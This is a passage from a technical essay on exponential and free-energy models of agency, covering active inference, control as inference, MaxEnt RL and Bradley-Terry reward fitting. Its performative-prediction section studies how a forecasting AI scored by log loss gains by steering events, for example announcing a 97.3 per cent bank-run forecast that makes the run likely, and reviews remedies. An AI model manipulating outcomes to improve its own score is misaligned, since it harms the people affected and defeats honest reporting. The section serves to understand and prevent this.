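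### Is the equivalence trivial?

Wentworth's proof takes two lines because the logarithm undoes the exponential. Any utility function on finitely many outcomes can be rewritten this way, so the result doesn't rule out any preference or predict any behaviour. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, note that if utilities are weakened to something like log-probabilities, the utility framework comes close to being able to explain arbitrary behaviour. For example, if a falling stone's target is the distribution of places where it lands, the KL divergence is zero and the stone counts as a perfect agent. If the target is uniform, every action has the same cross-entropy, so any behaviour is optimal. The description is informative only when the target is specified independently of the behaviour.

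Readers of Wentworth's post also objected that code length is a poor measure of how much an agent achieves. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states and an agent dislikes a randomly chosen quarter of them. Describing any state takes 100 bits, and describing one the agent likes takes 99.6, so the agent can get everything it wants by reducing the code length by only 0.4 bits. One answer is that the small number is correct, because it is easy to reach a state the agent likes when it likes three-quarters of them.

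I think that answer overlooks β. If the liked states have utility 1 and the others 0, moving from a disliked state to a liked one shortens the description by β/log 2 bits, and β can be any positive number. The number of bits saved therefore has the same arbitrary scale as utility. It also doesn't measure effort. Putting ten heavy rocks in the top row of a set of shelves narrows down their positions as much as putting them in the bottom row, but takes more work.

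Another difficulty is that an infinite list of outcomes may have no target distribution. If utility equals the number of paperclips and that number has no limit, the exponentials have an infinite sum and can't be normalised. We can impose a limit of N paperclips and then raise it. With β = log 2, a world with n paperclips takes almost exactly N + 1 − n bits to describe. For any fixed n, this length grows without limit as N rises, but one more paperclip always shortens the description by one bit. We can still compare outcomes, but only by their differences in utility, and the codes add nothing to those differences.

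The equivalence is still useful for checking a proposed loss. In the example with actions A and B, three losses looked like reasonable measures of the mismatch between the world and a target, but only one preserved the original preference. Wentworth hopes for more, including a theory of agency based on information theory, but he presents this as speculation. He also suspects that the neuroscientist Karl Friston had the same idea first.

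### Active inference

Friston's free energy principle began as a theory of how the cortex responds to the senses and grew into a general theory of behaviour. It starts from the fact that living things keep quantities such as blood sugar within a narrow range. In active inference, the part of the theory that deals with action, an agent has a distribution that gives high probability to the observations it prefers. For example, an animal "expects" to be fed and looks for food to make the expectation come true.

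The agent compares plans by their expected free energy, and lower values are better. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, gives two ways to break this quantity down. One subtracts the information gain, which is how much the agent expects its observations to reveal about the hidden state of the world:

expected free energy = H(predicted observations, preferred observations) − information gain.

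The cross-entropy here has the world first, so it represents expected utility. The information gain equals the entropy of the predicted observations minus their ambiguity, the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew the hidden state. Substituting this gives the other form:

expected free energy = KL(predicted from preferred observations) + ambiguity.

Expected free energy can therefore equal either the KL divergence or the cross-entropy, which ranked A and B differently. Suppose each action leaves the hidden state uncertain, and the agent then observes that state perfectly. The ambiguity is zero, so the expected free energy is the KL divergence, 0.637 for A and 0.000 for B, and the agent picks B. Suppose instead that each action leads to a known hidden state, but a noisy sensor produces the same observations with the same probabilities as before. The information gain is zero,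 so the expected free energy is the cross-entropy, 0.69266 for A and 0.69315 for B, and the agent picks A.

Gottwald and Braun point out this kind of reversal. The probabilities of the observations are the same in both cases, so an agent that cares only about observations should make the same choice. Learning about hidden states often helps with later decisions, as a defender of expected free energy can reply, but an expected-utility maximiser also seeks information when it can use it, and stops when it has no more decisions to make. Expected free energy counts information gain as a reward in its own right.

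Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, distinguishes "evidence" objectives from "divergence" objectives and uses the distinction to explain where information-seeking behaviour comes from. The difference here too is the entropy term. Minimising the divergence includes this term and so rewards variety, unlike maximising the average log-probability of the target.

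### The dark room

Critics of the claim that organisms minimise surprise ask why they don't stay in a dark, quiet room, where nothing would surprise them. Suppose an animal in the room is certain to see darkness, while outside it finds food with probability 0.8 and danger with probability 0.2. The entropy of its observations is 0 in the room and 0.50 nats outside, so an animal that wanted only predictability would stay in the room.

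The usual reply is that surprise in this theory is measured against the animal's preferred observations, not its current forecast. If the preferred distribution assigns probability 0.9 to food and 0.05 each to darkness and danger, the cross-entropy is 3.00 in the room and 0.68 outside, so the animal leaves. If it instead assigns 0.9 to darkness and 0.05 each to food and danger, the cross-entropy is 0.11 in the room and 3.00 outside, so the animal stays.

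This answers the objection, but only because we built a preference for food into the preferred distribution, just as we would have to write it into a utility function. The principle alone doesn't predict that animals leave dark rooms. Calling the preference an expectation can also be confusing, because a good forecaster in a dark room should expect darkness. If the animal learned its preferred distribution from experience in the same way as its forecasts, a long stay in the room would teach it to prefer the room. Kiefer notes that many simulations specify the preferences separately from the predictive model, though he doesn't consider this essential to active inference.

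Another reply relies on the information gain. An agent can learn little in a dark room, so a curious agent leaves it even without a strong preference for food. Once the agent knows its surroundings well, the information gain shrinks and the preferred distribution again determines what it does.

### Two notions of free energy

The term "free energy" has two meanings in this literature, and Gottwald and Braun argue that the shared name obscures a difference in purpose. One, which they call free energy from constraints, is the objective already used for softmax agents. It trades off expected utility against departure from a reference distribution.

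The other, variational free energy, is a method for calculating probabilities. Suppose a farmer believes that a field has good soil with probability 0.6, and that a large crop has probability 0.5 on good soil and 0.25 on poor soil. After a large crop, the farmer updates the soil probabilities using Bayes' rule. Multiplying the probability of each soil type by the probability of a large crop on it gives 0.3 for good soil and 0.1 for poor soil. Dividing these by their sum, 0.4, gives the updated probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25.

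With millions of possible hidden states, the sum may be too hard to calculate. The variational method instead tries out distributions g and minimises

F(g) = Σ g(s) log(g(s)/φ(s)),

where φ(s) is the unnormalised number for state s, here 0.3 or 0.1. A guess of 0.5 for each kind of soil has a free energy of 1.060. The minimum, 0.916, is at 0.75 and 0.25, and it equals −log 0.4. The farmer isn't trading anything off here, and the answer is the same one that division would give.

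Setting φ = exp(βU) makes the two formulas the same, up to sign and a factor of β. But this doesn't explain why a given φ should come from a utility function or what would determine β. In a problem with a constraint, such as a limit on how far a policy may depart from a reference policy, the constraint determines β.

Active inference applies the variational method to action by combining the agent's predictions and its preferred distribution into a single φ. Gottwald and Braun object that Bayesian inference provides no rule for combining them. Researchers have proposed several ways, which lead to different behaviour even in simple grid worlds. In the most popular version, φ also depends on the agent's current beliefs about future states, so φ changes while the agent is fitting a distribution to it. The usual algorithms avoid this by minimising one free energy for perception and another for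 action. This weakens the common claim that perception and action minimise the same quantity in active inference.

### Forecasts that change events

A forecaster can also become an actor without having been given a preferred distribution. *Performative prediction* is the term for forecasts that influence the events they are about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the examples of stock-price predictions that affect trading and medical predictions whose purpose is to prevent the illness they predict. If the forecaster minimises log loss, the forecast p now influences both places in the cross-entropy. Let f(p) be the true probability of the event after the forecaster announces p. The expected loss is

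L(p) = H(f(p), p) = entropy of f(p) + KL(f(p) from p).

The forecaster can lower the divergence by predicting accurately, and it can lower the entropy by making the event more predictable.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers are more likely to withdraw their money if the forecast is high. The true probability of a run is

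f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

At 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, f(p) = p and the last term is zero, so these forecasts are accurate once announced. Oesterheld and colleagues call them fixed points and use them as the standard of honesty. The table shows the log loss for each fixed point and for the best forecasts near the two ends.

| Forecast | True probability of a run | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
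| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.673 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 0.055 | 0.086 | 0.301 |
| 0.973 | 0.937 | 0.252 |

Announcing a 97.3 per cent chance of a run gives the lowest loss and makes the true chance 94 per cent. An honest forecast of 10 per cent would leave the bank fairly safe, but its loss is higher. The loss is lower for the near-certain run because it is easier to predict than an uncertain outcome, not because log loss contains a preference for bank runs. Compared with an honest forecast of 90 per cent, announcing 97.3 per cent increases the divergence by 0.018 and reduces the entropy by 0.091.

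The slope of the loss separates the two incentives:

L′(p) = (p − f(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − f′(p) log(p/(1 − p)).

The first term is the ordinary slope for a proper loss, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second term comes from the forecast's influence on the event, and it is zero only if a small change in the forecast does not affect the event or if p is one half. At the fixed point of 0.9, the second term is −1.41, so raising the forecast lowers the loss.

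Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no strictly proper loss avoids this problem in every case, even when the forecaster's influence is damped enough that there is only one fixed point. They also prove that if the influence varies smoothly and is drawn at random from a broad family, a best forecast that gives every outcome a positive probability is almost never a fixed point. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, had already shown that proper losses can reward manipulation in forecasts of yes-or-no events.

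To estimate the size of the error, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes, in which the true probabilities depended linearly on the forecast. Under a version of squared error, the average distance between the best forecast and the true probabilities was 0.10, and in a quarter of the worlds it was more than 0.138. Because the worlds were random, these figures show that large errors are possible, but not how often they would occur in banking or medicine.

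The paper is motivated by oracle AI, a proposed system that answers questions without pursuing goals of its own. A proper loss gives such a system a reason to steer events if the system takes account of its influence on them, even though the loss seems a natural objective for answering questions.

### Removing the incentive to steer

One remedy is to treat the event probabilities as fixed when adjusting the forecaster. The forecaster announces p, observes f(p), moves its forecast to f(p), and repeats. This keeps the first term of the slope and discards the second, as ordinary training on recorded data does. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 0.5 ends at 0.1, and one that starts at 0.7 ends at 0.9. Both final forecasts match the probabilities they produce, and neither forecaster aims for a run, but whether the bank is likely to survive depends on the starting forecast.

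Another approach is to change the loss. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper losses that bring the best forecast arbitrarily close to the truth, given a limit on the forecaster's influence. No proper loss does this when there are three or more outcomes. Their losses make accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on one could be inaccurate near 0.5 and accurate near 0.67.

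Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, have the forecaster predict the outcome under each possible action. Suppose officials order social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above one half, and distancing always prevents the cases. A high forecast then leads to distancing and few cases, while a low forecast leads to no distancing and many cases, so no unconditional forecast is correct. The conditional forecast "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the officials do.

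Proper losses can still reward dishonest conditional forecasts. Suppose treatment X works half the time and treatment Y works 10 per cent of the time, and a doctor uses whichever has the higher forecast. If the forecaster is honest, the doctor chooses X and the expected log loss is 0.693. If the forecaster claims that X works only 5 per cent of the time, the doctor chooses Y, so the false claim is never scored and the expected loss falls to 0.325.

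*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a zero-sum competition between two forecasters, each scored on the difference between its loss and the other's. The entropy of the outcome raises both losses equally, so it cancels in the difference, and neither forecaster benefits from a more predictable treatment. The paper proves that zero-sum competition removes the incentive to influence the choice, and that only zero-sum competition does so while letting the decision-maker always take the best action. In experiments in a toy environment, models trained this way did not learn to steer the choice. But the cancellation depends on the forecasters being equally well informed. A forecaster that knew more than its rival about treatment Y would gain from having the doctor choose Y.

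Boeken and colleagues also suggest scoring forecasts by an estimate of the divergence alone, without the entropy. For a yes-or-no event, two independent outcomes y₁ and y₂ under the same forecast p are enough for this estimate, because the average of (p − y₁)(p − y₂) is (p − f(p))². In the bank example, the average score is zero at all three fixed points and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster has no reason to announce 0.973, but also no reason to prefer the forecast that keeps the bank safe to the one that probably ruins it. The estimate also needs two independent outcomes, but a newspaper forecasting a run on one bank observes only one.

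## Planning treated as probabilistic inference

So far, the exponential formula has given probabilities to the options in a single choice. In a series of choices, each action also affects which options come next. Researchers extend the formula to a series by assuming that every step went well and inferring which actions the agent probably took. They call this control as inference, and the standard account is Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018).

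### Conditioning on success

The agent moves through a series of states. At each step it takes an action, receives a reward r and enters a new state, and the probabilities of the possible new states are called the dynamics. Levine adds an invented yes-or-no variable to every step, the optimality variable, and sets

P(step is optimal) = exp(r).

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward may be positive. If the number of steps is fixed, we can meet this condition by subtracting the highest possible reward from every reward. (If an action could end the series early, the subtraction would favour ending it.)

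Now suppose that every step was optimal and apply Bayes' rule. The probabilities of separate steps multiply, so the rewards in the exponents add up:

P(sequence, given that every step was optimal) ∝ P(sequence) × exp(total reward).

For example, a robot can go left, into a room with two exits worth 1 each, or right, into a room with one exit worth 1.5. Each action has a certain outcome, and the three routes start out equally probable. Subtracting 1.5 from each route's value and exponentiating gives optimality probabilities of 0.61, 0.61 and 1. Conditioning on optimality then gives the routes probabilities of 0.27, 0.27 and 0.45, so the robot goes left 55 per cent of the time, although the best exit is on the right.

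We can get the same answer by working backwards from the exits. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the summed exp(total reward) of all routes onward from state s, and let Q(s, a) be the same quantity for routes that begin with action a. Then

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(next state),

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a),

and the agent takes action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)). This is the soft Bellman equation. In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is simply the largest Q(s, a). The room on the left has a soft value of log(e + e) = 1.69 and the room on the right has 1.5, while an ordinary maximiser would value them at 1 and 1.5 and go right. With an inverse temperature β, V(s) becomes (1/β) log Σ exp(βQ).

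The optimality variable is a modelling choice, and the agent never observes that its steps were optimal. The exponential is attractive because it turns a sum of rewards into a product of probabilities, though Levine grants that it might at first seem "a peculiar and arbitrary choice". Setting the probability to 1/(1 − r) would also favour better steps, but it would produce different behaviour from the same rewards. The starting probabilities also affect behaviour. If the robot began with even odds at each junction instead of among routes, it would go left only 38 per cent of the time. The practical benefit of treating planning as inference, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), is that every advance in approximate inference becomes a candidate algorithm for reinforcement learning.

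### Optimism about chance

The method goes wrong when the next state is random. The first equation then becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(next state)],

where E is the average over the possible next states. Suppose β is 1 and the agent can take a sure reward of 1 or a 10 per cent chance of 5. Expected reward favours the sure option, by 1 to 0.5. Conditioning values the gamble at log(0.1·e⁵ + 0.9) = 2.76, and the agent takes it 85 per cent of the time. If losing the gamble cost 100 instead of nothing, its value would still be 2.70, although its expected reward would be −89.5.

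If we learn that an agent gambled and that everything went well, Bayes' rule correctly puts the probability that it won at 94 per cent. But the agent has to choose before the draw, when its chance of winning is still 10 per cent. Planning with the 94 per cent figure makes the agent too optimistic, and the economics survey calls this optimism an artifact of exact inference.

The error can also be described as using exp(reward) instead of reward as the utility function, because conditioning ranks lotteries by the average of exp(reward). The exponential keeps outcomes in the same order but widens the gaps between high rewards more than those between low ones, so it changes the ranking of lotteries. If a designer has already chosen rewards that represent a preference over lotteries, conditioning replaces that preference with one that seeks more risk.

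Raising β makes this worse. The value of the gamble, (1/β) log(0.1·exp(5β) + 0.9), passes 1 when β is about 0.3 and approaches 5 as β grows. In exact conditioning, β therefore controls both how randomly the agent acts and how much risk it accepts. In *What type of inference is planning?* (2024), Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues separate the two. Their agent always picks the best policy, and a parameter λ sets only its attitude to risk. As λ approaches zero, the agent maximises expected reward. They conclude that the kinds of inference previously used for planning are adequate only in environments with little randomness.

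A language model writing text meets that condition, because it simply adds each new word to the text so far. It no longer does when it uses tools or talks to people, because the responses it receives can be random. *Follow the Winners* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning by reinforcement learning, notes that control as inference matches optimal control under specific modelling assumptions.

### Keeping the dynamics fixed

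Levine traces the optimism to an assumption that the agent can influence the dynamics, subject to a penalty. A real agent can't change the odds of the gamble. If it could, and the KL divergence from the true odds were subtracted from its expected reward, the most it could get would be 2.76, by the variational principle. Raising the chance of winning from 10 to 94.3 per cent brings the expected reward to 4.71, and subtracting the penalty of 1.96 leaves 2.76.

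The remedy is to let only the policy vary. Among all the distributions over sequences that combine the true dynamics with some policy, the agent picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the conditioned distribution. The dynamics appear in both distributions and cancel, so the agent maximises

the sum over steps of (expected reward + entropy of the policy).

The first equation becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(next state)],

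and V(s) is the same log-sum-exp as before. The gamble is now worth 0.5, and the agent takes it 38 per cent of the time. Training on this objective is known as maximum entropy reinforcement learning, or MaxEnt RL.

Here the exact answer is undesirable, whereas variational methods are usually used because the exact answer is too hard to compute. In a random environment, the case for the soft Bellman equation therefore depends on whether the designer wants the entropy term, and assuming that success has been observed does little to justify the equation.

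*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) uses no optimality variables. Its method gives each complete deterministic policy a weight of exp(expected reward), draws one in proportion to these weights and follows it. In the choice between the sure reward and the gamble, this gives the same probabilities as the variational version. The two methods differ when an agent can return to a state. In one example, action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while action B gives no reward and may send the agent back to the start. Tolpin's agent commits to B 27 per cent of the time, however likely a return is. If B leads back 90 per cent of the time, the MaxEnt agent chooses B on 78 per cent of its visits to the start, because each return adds another entropy bonus.

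### β as the price of information

Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun reach similar formulas by considering the resources that decisions use. In *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010), they look for utilities that are higher for more probable events and that add up, apart from a constant, when events combine. For example, the utility of coffee and a croissant should be the utility of the coffee plus that of the croissant given the coffee. Only the logarithm of probability meets these conditions, up to a constant and a positive factor. The argument assumes that an agent desires what it does often. It is mainly useful for the case where an agent with a default policy receives a new goal and maximises the free-energy objective, with the default as the reference distribution.

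In this account, 1/β is the gain in utility needed to justify one more nat of divergence from the default. Gottwald and Braun (2018), in *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints*, start instead from a limit on this divergence, which represents how much information the agent can process, and the limit determines β. For options worth 2, 1 and 0 and a uniform default, a limit of 0.27 nats gives a β of 1, and a limit of 0.89 gives 3. If we double the utilities, the same limit halves β and the agent's behaviour stays the same. With a fixed β, the behaviour would depend on the scale of the utilities.

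Gottwald and Braun use the divergence as a proxy for any resource, arguing that the use of every resource must increase with the information processed. If that is true, it justifies a limit on the divergence, because limiting an increasing function of the divergence also limits the divergence itself. A constant penalty per nat would require resource use to increase linearly with the divergence.

In *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, Ortega and Braun (2012) also interpret β as the number of options an agent samples before taking the best. They prove that this sampling rule and softmax converge as β grows, but by then both pick the best option almost every time. With the same three options, softmax at β = 3 picks the best one 95 per cent of the time, while taking the best of three random draws picks it 70 per cent of the time. Changing the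 unit of utility also changes the effect of a given β in softmax, but not the effect of a given number of draws.

The same paper's idea of giving each point in a plan its own β helps more with the problem of chance. The table applies this idea to the 10 per cent chance of 5, using the true odds as the reference distribution.

| β at the random event | Value of the gamble | What the agent assumes |
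|---|---|---|
| No upper limit | 5 | Chance always picks the best result |
| 1 | 2.76 | Chance favours the agent, as in exact conditioning |
| 0 | 0.50 | Chance follows the true odds |
| −1 | 0.10 | Chance works against the agent |
| No lower limit | 0 | An opponent picks the worst result |

Ortega and Braun suggest that β reflects how much control the agent has over an event. The variational version of control as inference uses a positive β for the agent's choices and a β of zero for chance events.

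These accounts differ over what would change β in the agent's own choices. In control as inference, β sets the strength of the invented evidence, and Levine notes that β can always be absorbed into the reward. If β reflects how the agent trades reward against the effort of processing information, an experimenter could test whether β falls and behaviour moves towards the agent's default when the agent has less time or computing power. Tolpin ties the scale of the rewards to uncertainty about preferences, so that larger rewards mean a firmer preference and a more predictable choice.

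### Exploring an unknown environment

The discussion so far assumes that the agent knows the rewards and the dynamics. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) that control as inference performs badly when the agent has to learn them, because it ignores the agent's uncertainty about them.

One test problem has N actions and many rounds. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to N give slightly less than 1. Action 2 gives either 2 every time or −2 every time, with equal probability, so trying it once reveals its reward. The best plan is to try action 2 first and switch to action 1 if the reward is −2. Regret is the total reward lost compared with an agent that knew action 2's reward from the start. The best plan has an average regret of 1.5, while Thompson sampling has an average regret of 2.

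An agent that applies softmax to its average estimates gives action 2 a value of 0 and rarely tries it. O'Donoghue and colleagues propose K-learning, which replaces the average with

(1/β) log E[exp(βμ)],

where μ is the action's unknown mean reward and E averages over the agent's beliefs about it. At β = 1, this raises the value of action 2 from 0 to 1.32. The table gives the chance of trying action 2 in the first round when N is 100 and the other actions pay 0.999.

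| β | Softmax over average estimates | K-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 0.007% | 43% |
| 10 | 0.00005% | 99% |

With a suitable β, K-learning's regret is at most about 2.2, whereas the regret of softmax over averages grows at least in proportion to the number of actions.

The fix uses the same formula that made the agent too optimistic about chance, but here optimism helps because the agent learns from the result. If action 2 is bad, the agent loses 3 once, and if it is good, the agent gains 1 in every round, so trying it is better on average when there are more than three rounds. A known 10 per cent chance of 5 is worse on average than a sure 1, however often the agent takes it. The agent should therefore use the exponential average for its uncertainty about mean rewards and the expected value for ordinary chance.

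A second test, DeepSea, requires a long run of correct moves. The agent starts at the top left of a grid, drops one row at each step and moves left or right. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, and the only positive reward is in the bottom right corner. The agent must go right every time to reach it. On a grid with 20 rows, random moves would succeed about once in a million episodes. Thompson sampling and K-learning handled larger grids well, both with tables of values and with small neural networks, but soft Q-learning, a standard algorithm based on the soft Bellman equation, did not. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that such algorithms can do extremely well where exploration is not the main difficulty, and they leave open how well K-learning scales to large problems.

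Later work mostly accepts the objection and tries to add what is missing. *EUBRL* (2025) splits the optimality variable into two cases, according to whether the agent is uncertain, and directs exploration towards what the agent doesn't know. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) both note that standard planning as inference has no explicit drive to reduce uncertainty, and add one from active inference.

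### Robustness to changed conditions

The best defence of the entropy term doesn't mention inference. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove that MaxEnt RL maximises a guaranteed level of reward when an opponent may alter the rewards within limits. Fudenberg and colleagues had described such an opponent for single choices. For one decision, the opponent may replace each reward r(a) with any r′(a) that satisfies

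log Σ exp(r(a) − r′(a)) ≤ ε.

Suppose the original rewards are 2 and 1. If ε is zero, the opponent can't lower either reward, but it can raise them unequally. The softmax policy then guarantees an average of 2.31, while always taking the first option guarantees only 2, because the opponent can put nearly all of the increase on the second. A larger ε lets the opponent lower rewards too, but it reduces every policy's guarantee by the same amount, so softmax remains the best policy. The guarantee is useful only if the changes allowed to the opponent resemble those a designer expects.

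Guarding against changes in the dynamics requires training with a different reward. For a task with T steps and positive rewards, Eysenbach and Levine use (1/T) log r plus the entropy of the next state. The logarithm reduces the weight of high rewards, whereas the exponential increased it and made exact conditioning risk-seeking. The next-state entropy is hard to estimate unless it is the same everywhere, which they list as a limitation. Policies with higher entropy are protected against larger changes, so the protection depends on a large entropy bonus.

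Their experiments support the idea. In a simulated task of inserting a peg into a hole, they searched for the shift in the hole's position that most worsened each policy's performance. Standard and MaxEnt policies both succeeded almost every time against small shifts. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the MaxEnt policy succeeded, and beyond that neither did. The standard policy always took the same route to the hole, while the MaxEnt policy had learned many routes.

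The earlier paper *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) shows that for any set of possible rewards, there is a single reward whose MaxEnt policy is the best protection against the whole set. But finding that reward requires first solving the robust problem and then taking the logarithm of the solution's probabilities. Any policy with positive probabilities is the softmax of the logarithms of its probabilities, so the theorem is not evidence that entropy protects against anything.

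Experiments by Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* found that entropy regularisation made policies for chaotic systems more robust to noisy observations. But experiments by Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025) in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* found that it can cause failure in control tasks that need precise actions.

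At β = 1, a state with one action worth 3 and 50 actions worth 0 has a soft value of 4.25. A state with 100 actions worth 0 has a soft value of 4.61, so the agent would prefer the second state, even though only the first offers any reward. Raising β to 2 reverses the ranking, but it also lowers the policy's entropy, which the robustness guarantee depends on.

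## Fitting a reward function to human choices

The exponential formula turns given rewards into choice probabilities. Developers of language models usually start with a record of people's choices and want a reward function that explains them. They use the same formula to infer rewards from the choices, which serve as the data for a loss.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. If r is the reward function and the annotator chooses by softmax, then

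P(A over B) = exp(βr(A)) / (exp(βr(A)) + exp(βr(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(r(A) − r(B)))).

The last expression is the logistic function of β times the difference in reward. This is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The loss for one comparison is the log loss on the annotator's actual choice:

loss = log(1 + exp(−β(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))).

In RLHF, r is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Training lowers the average loss over many comparisons by raising the rewards of chosen responses and lowering those of rejected ones.

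Suppose 73 per cent of annotators prefer A to B. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is 0.73, so β times the reward gap must equal log(0.73/0.27), which is 0.995. The gap is therefore about 1 if β = 1 and about 0.1 if β = 10. Both combinations give the same loss, 0.583, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the gap, so the choices determine only that product.

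In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that almost everyone trains on pairs of responses labelled "chosen" and "rejected". Annotators often give more detail than this. For early versions of Claude, they marked each comparison on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Reducing these marks to a winner and a loser discards the reported strength of each preference.

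### Inconsistency as weakness of preference

When the labels record only which response won, the strength of a preference has to be estimated from how consistently one response beats the other. A response that wins nearly every time gets a much higher reward than the other, and one that wins slightly more than half the time gets a slightly higher reward.

The fitted reward can badly understate the importance of a difference that is hard to notice. Suppose 99 per cent of annotators prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. The fitted reward gap at β = 1 is log(99), or 4.60. Suppose also that only 60 per cent prefer an answer with a safe drug dose to one with a dangerous dose, because most annotators don't know the right dose and guess. That gap is 0.41, so the spelling mistake counts as about eleven times as bad as the dangerous dose. Using von Neumann and Morgenstern's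 method, we would tell the annotators the facts and then ask what risk of a dangerous dose they would accept to avoid a spelling mistake. Their answers would give a very different ratio.

If every annotator prefers A, no finite gap minimises the loss. The gap keeps growing until training stops or a penalty on large rewards limits it.

Inferring the strength of a preference from how consistently people choose makes sense if every comparison is equally noisy, as it is when each option gets independent Gumbel noise from the same distribution. Researchers can also test the model, because it predicts that log-odds add. If A beats B 73 per cent of the time and B beats C 73 per cent of the time, A should beat C 88 per cent of the time. The usual measure of a reward model doesn't test this, because it counts how often the chosen response has the higher reward and ignores how much higher it is. Lambert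 calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", since it measures neither the quality of the final language model nor what people want from it.

He also doubts that annotators have the stable preferences that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires. Their preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is framed and can be intransitive when the responses are complex.

### People who disagree

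The fit can get even the order of two responses wrong if it pools choices from people who want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of people value response A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 40 per cent value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone picks the response they value more, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But the average utility is 0.6 for A and 4 for B.

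Noise in individual choices can reverse the result, even when people's utilities stay the same. If each person chooses by softmax with β = 1, the people who slightly prefer A often pick B, while those who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A is then chosen only 44 per cent of the time, and the fit ranks B first. With β above about 1.6, people choose consistently enough that the fit ranks A first again.

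If the 40 per cent valued B at 0.5 instead of 10, people who always pick their favourite would make exactly the same choices, but A would now have the higher average utility, 0.6 against 0.2. No method that sees only these choices can tell the two cases apart. (Averaging also assumes a common scale for different people's utilities.)

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. It could be the annotator's identity, a passing mistake, or which instructions the annotator was following. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on customers'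 choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

### Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against all the others. At the minimum of the loss, the slope with respect to each reward is zero, so each response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. At β = 1, writing σ for the logistic function,

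Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a over b),

where both sums run over all responses b, and a response "beats" itself half the time. The left side is an increasing function of r(a), and it is the same function for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward. The theorem assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward function that can take any values.

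The Borda count of a response depends on which other responses annotators compare it with. In the table, 60 per cent of people like detail and the other 40 per cent dislike long answers.

| Answer | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Average utility | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Brief | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Vague | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 | −1.24 |

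The detailed answer has the highest average utility, and a majority of annotators prefers it to each of the others. But the fit ranks the brief answer first, because annotators always choose it over the vague one. If annotators never saw the vague answer, the fit would rank the detailed answer first.

Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. If the people who like detail claimed to prefer the vague answer to the brief one, the brief answer's win rate would fall to 0.40 and the detailed answer would come first.

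*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports the same kind of reversal in policies trained on synthetic preferences. With two alternatives, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the majority's favourite. Adding a third shifted nearly all of it to the other original alternative. The paper proposes a maximal lottery instead, which is a distribution over responses whose draws win at least half the time on average against draws from any other distribution. Policies trained towards this target chose the majority's favourite in both cases. In the table, a maximal lottery would always pick the detailed answer. But it too does not account for strength of preference, so with the 60 per cent who value A at 1 and the 40 per cent who value B at 10, it would pick A.

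Ignoring the strength of people's preferences can be useful. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for a response with its percentile among all the responses, then averages the percentiles. This limits the influence of a few people with extreme and possibly dangerous preferences, but also that of the students who need the grants.

### Learning a distribution of rewards

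The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a distribution of possible utilities instead of a single reward. One version learns a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response and sets

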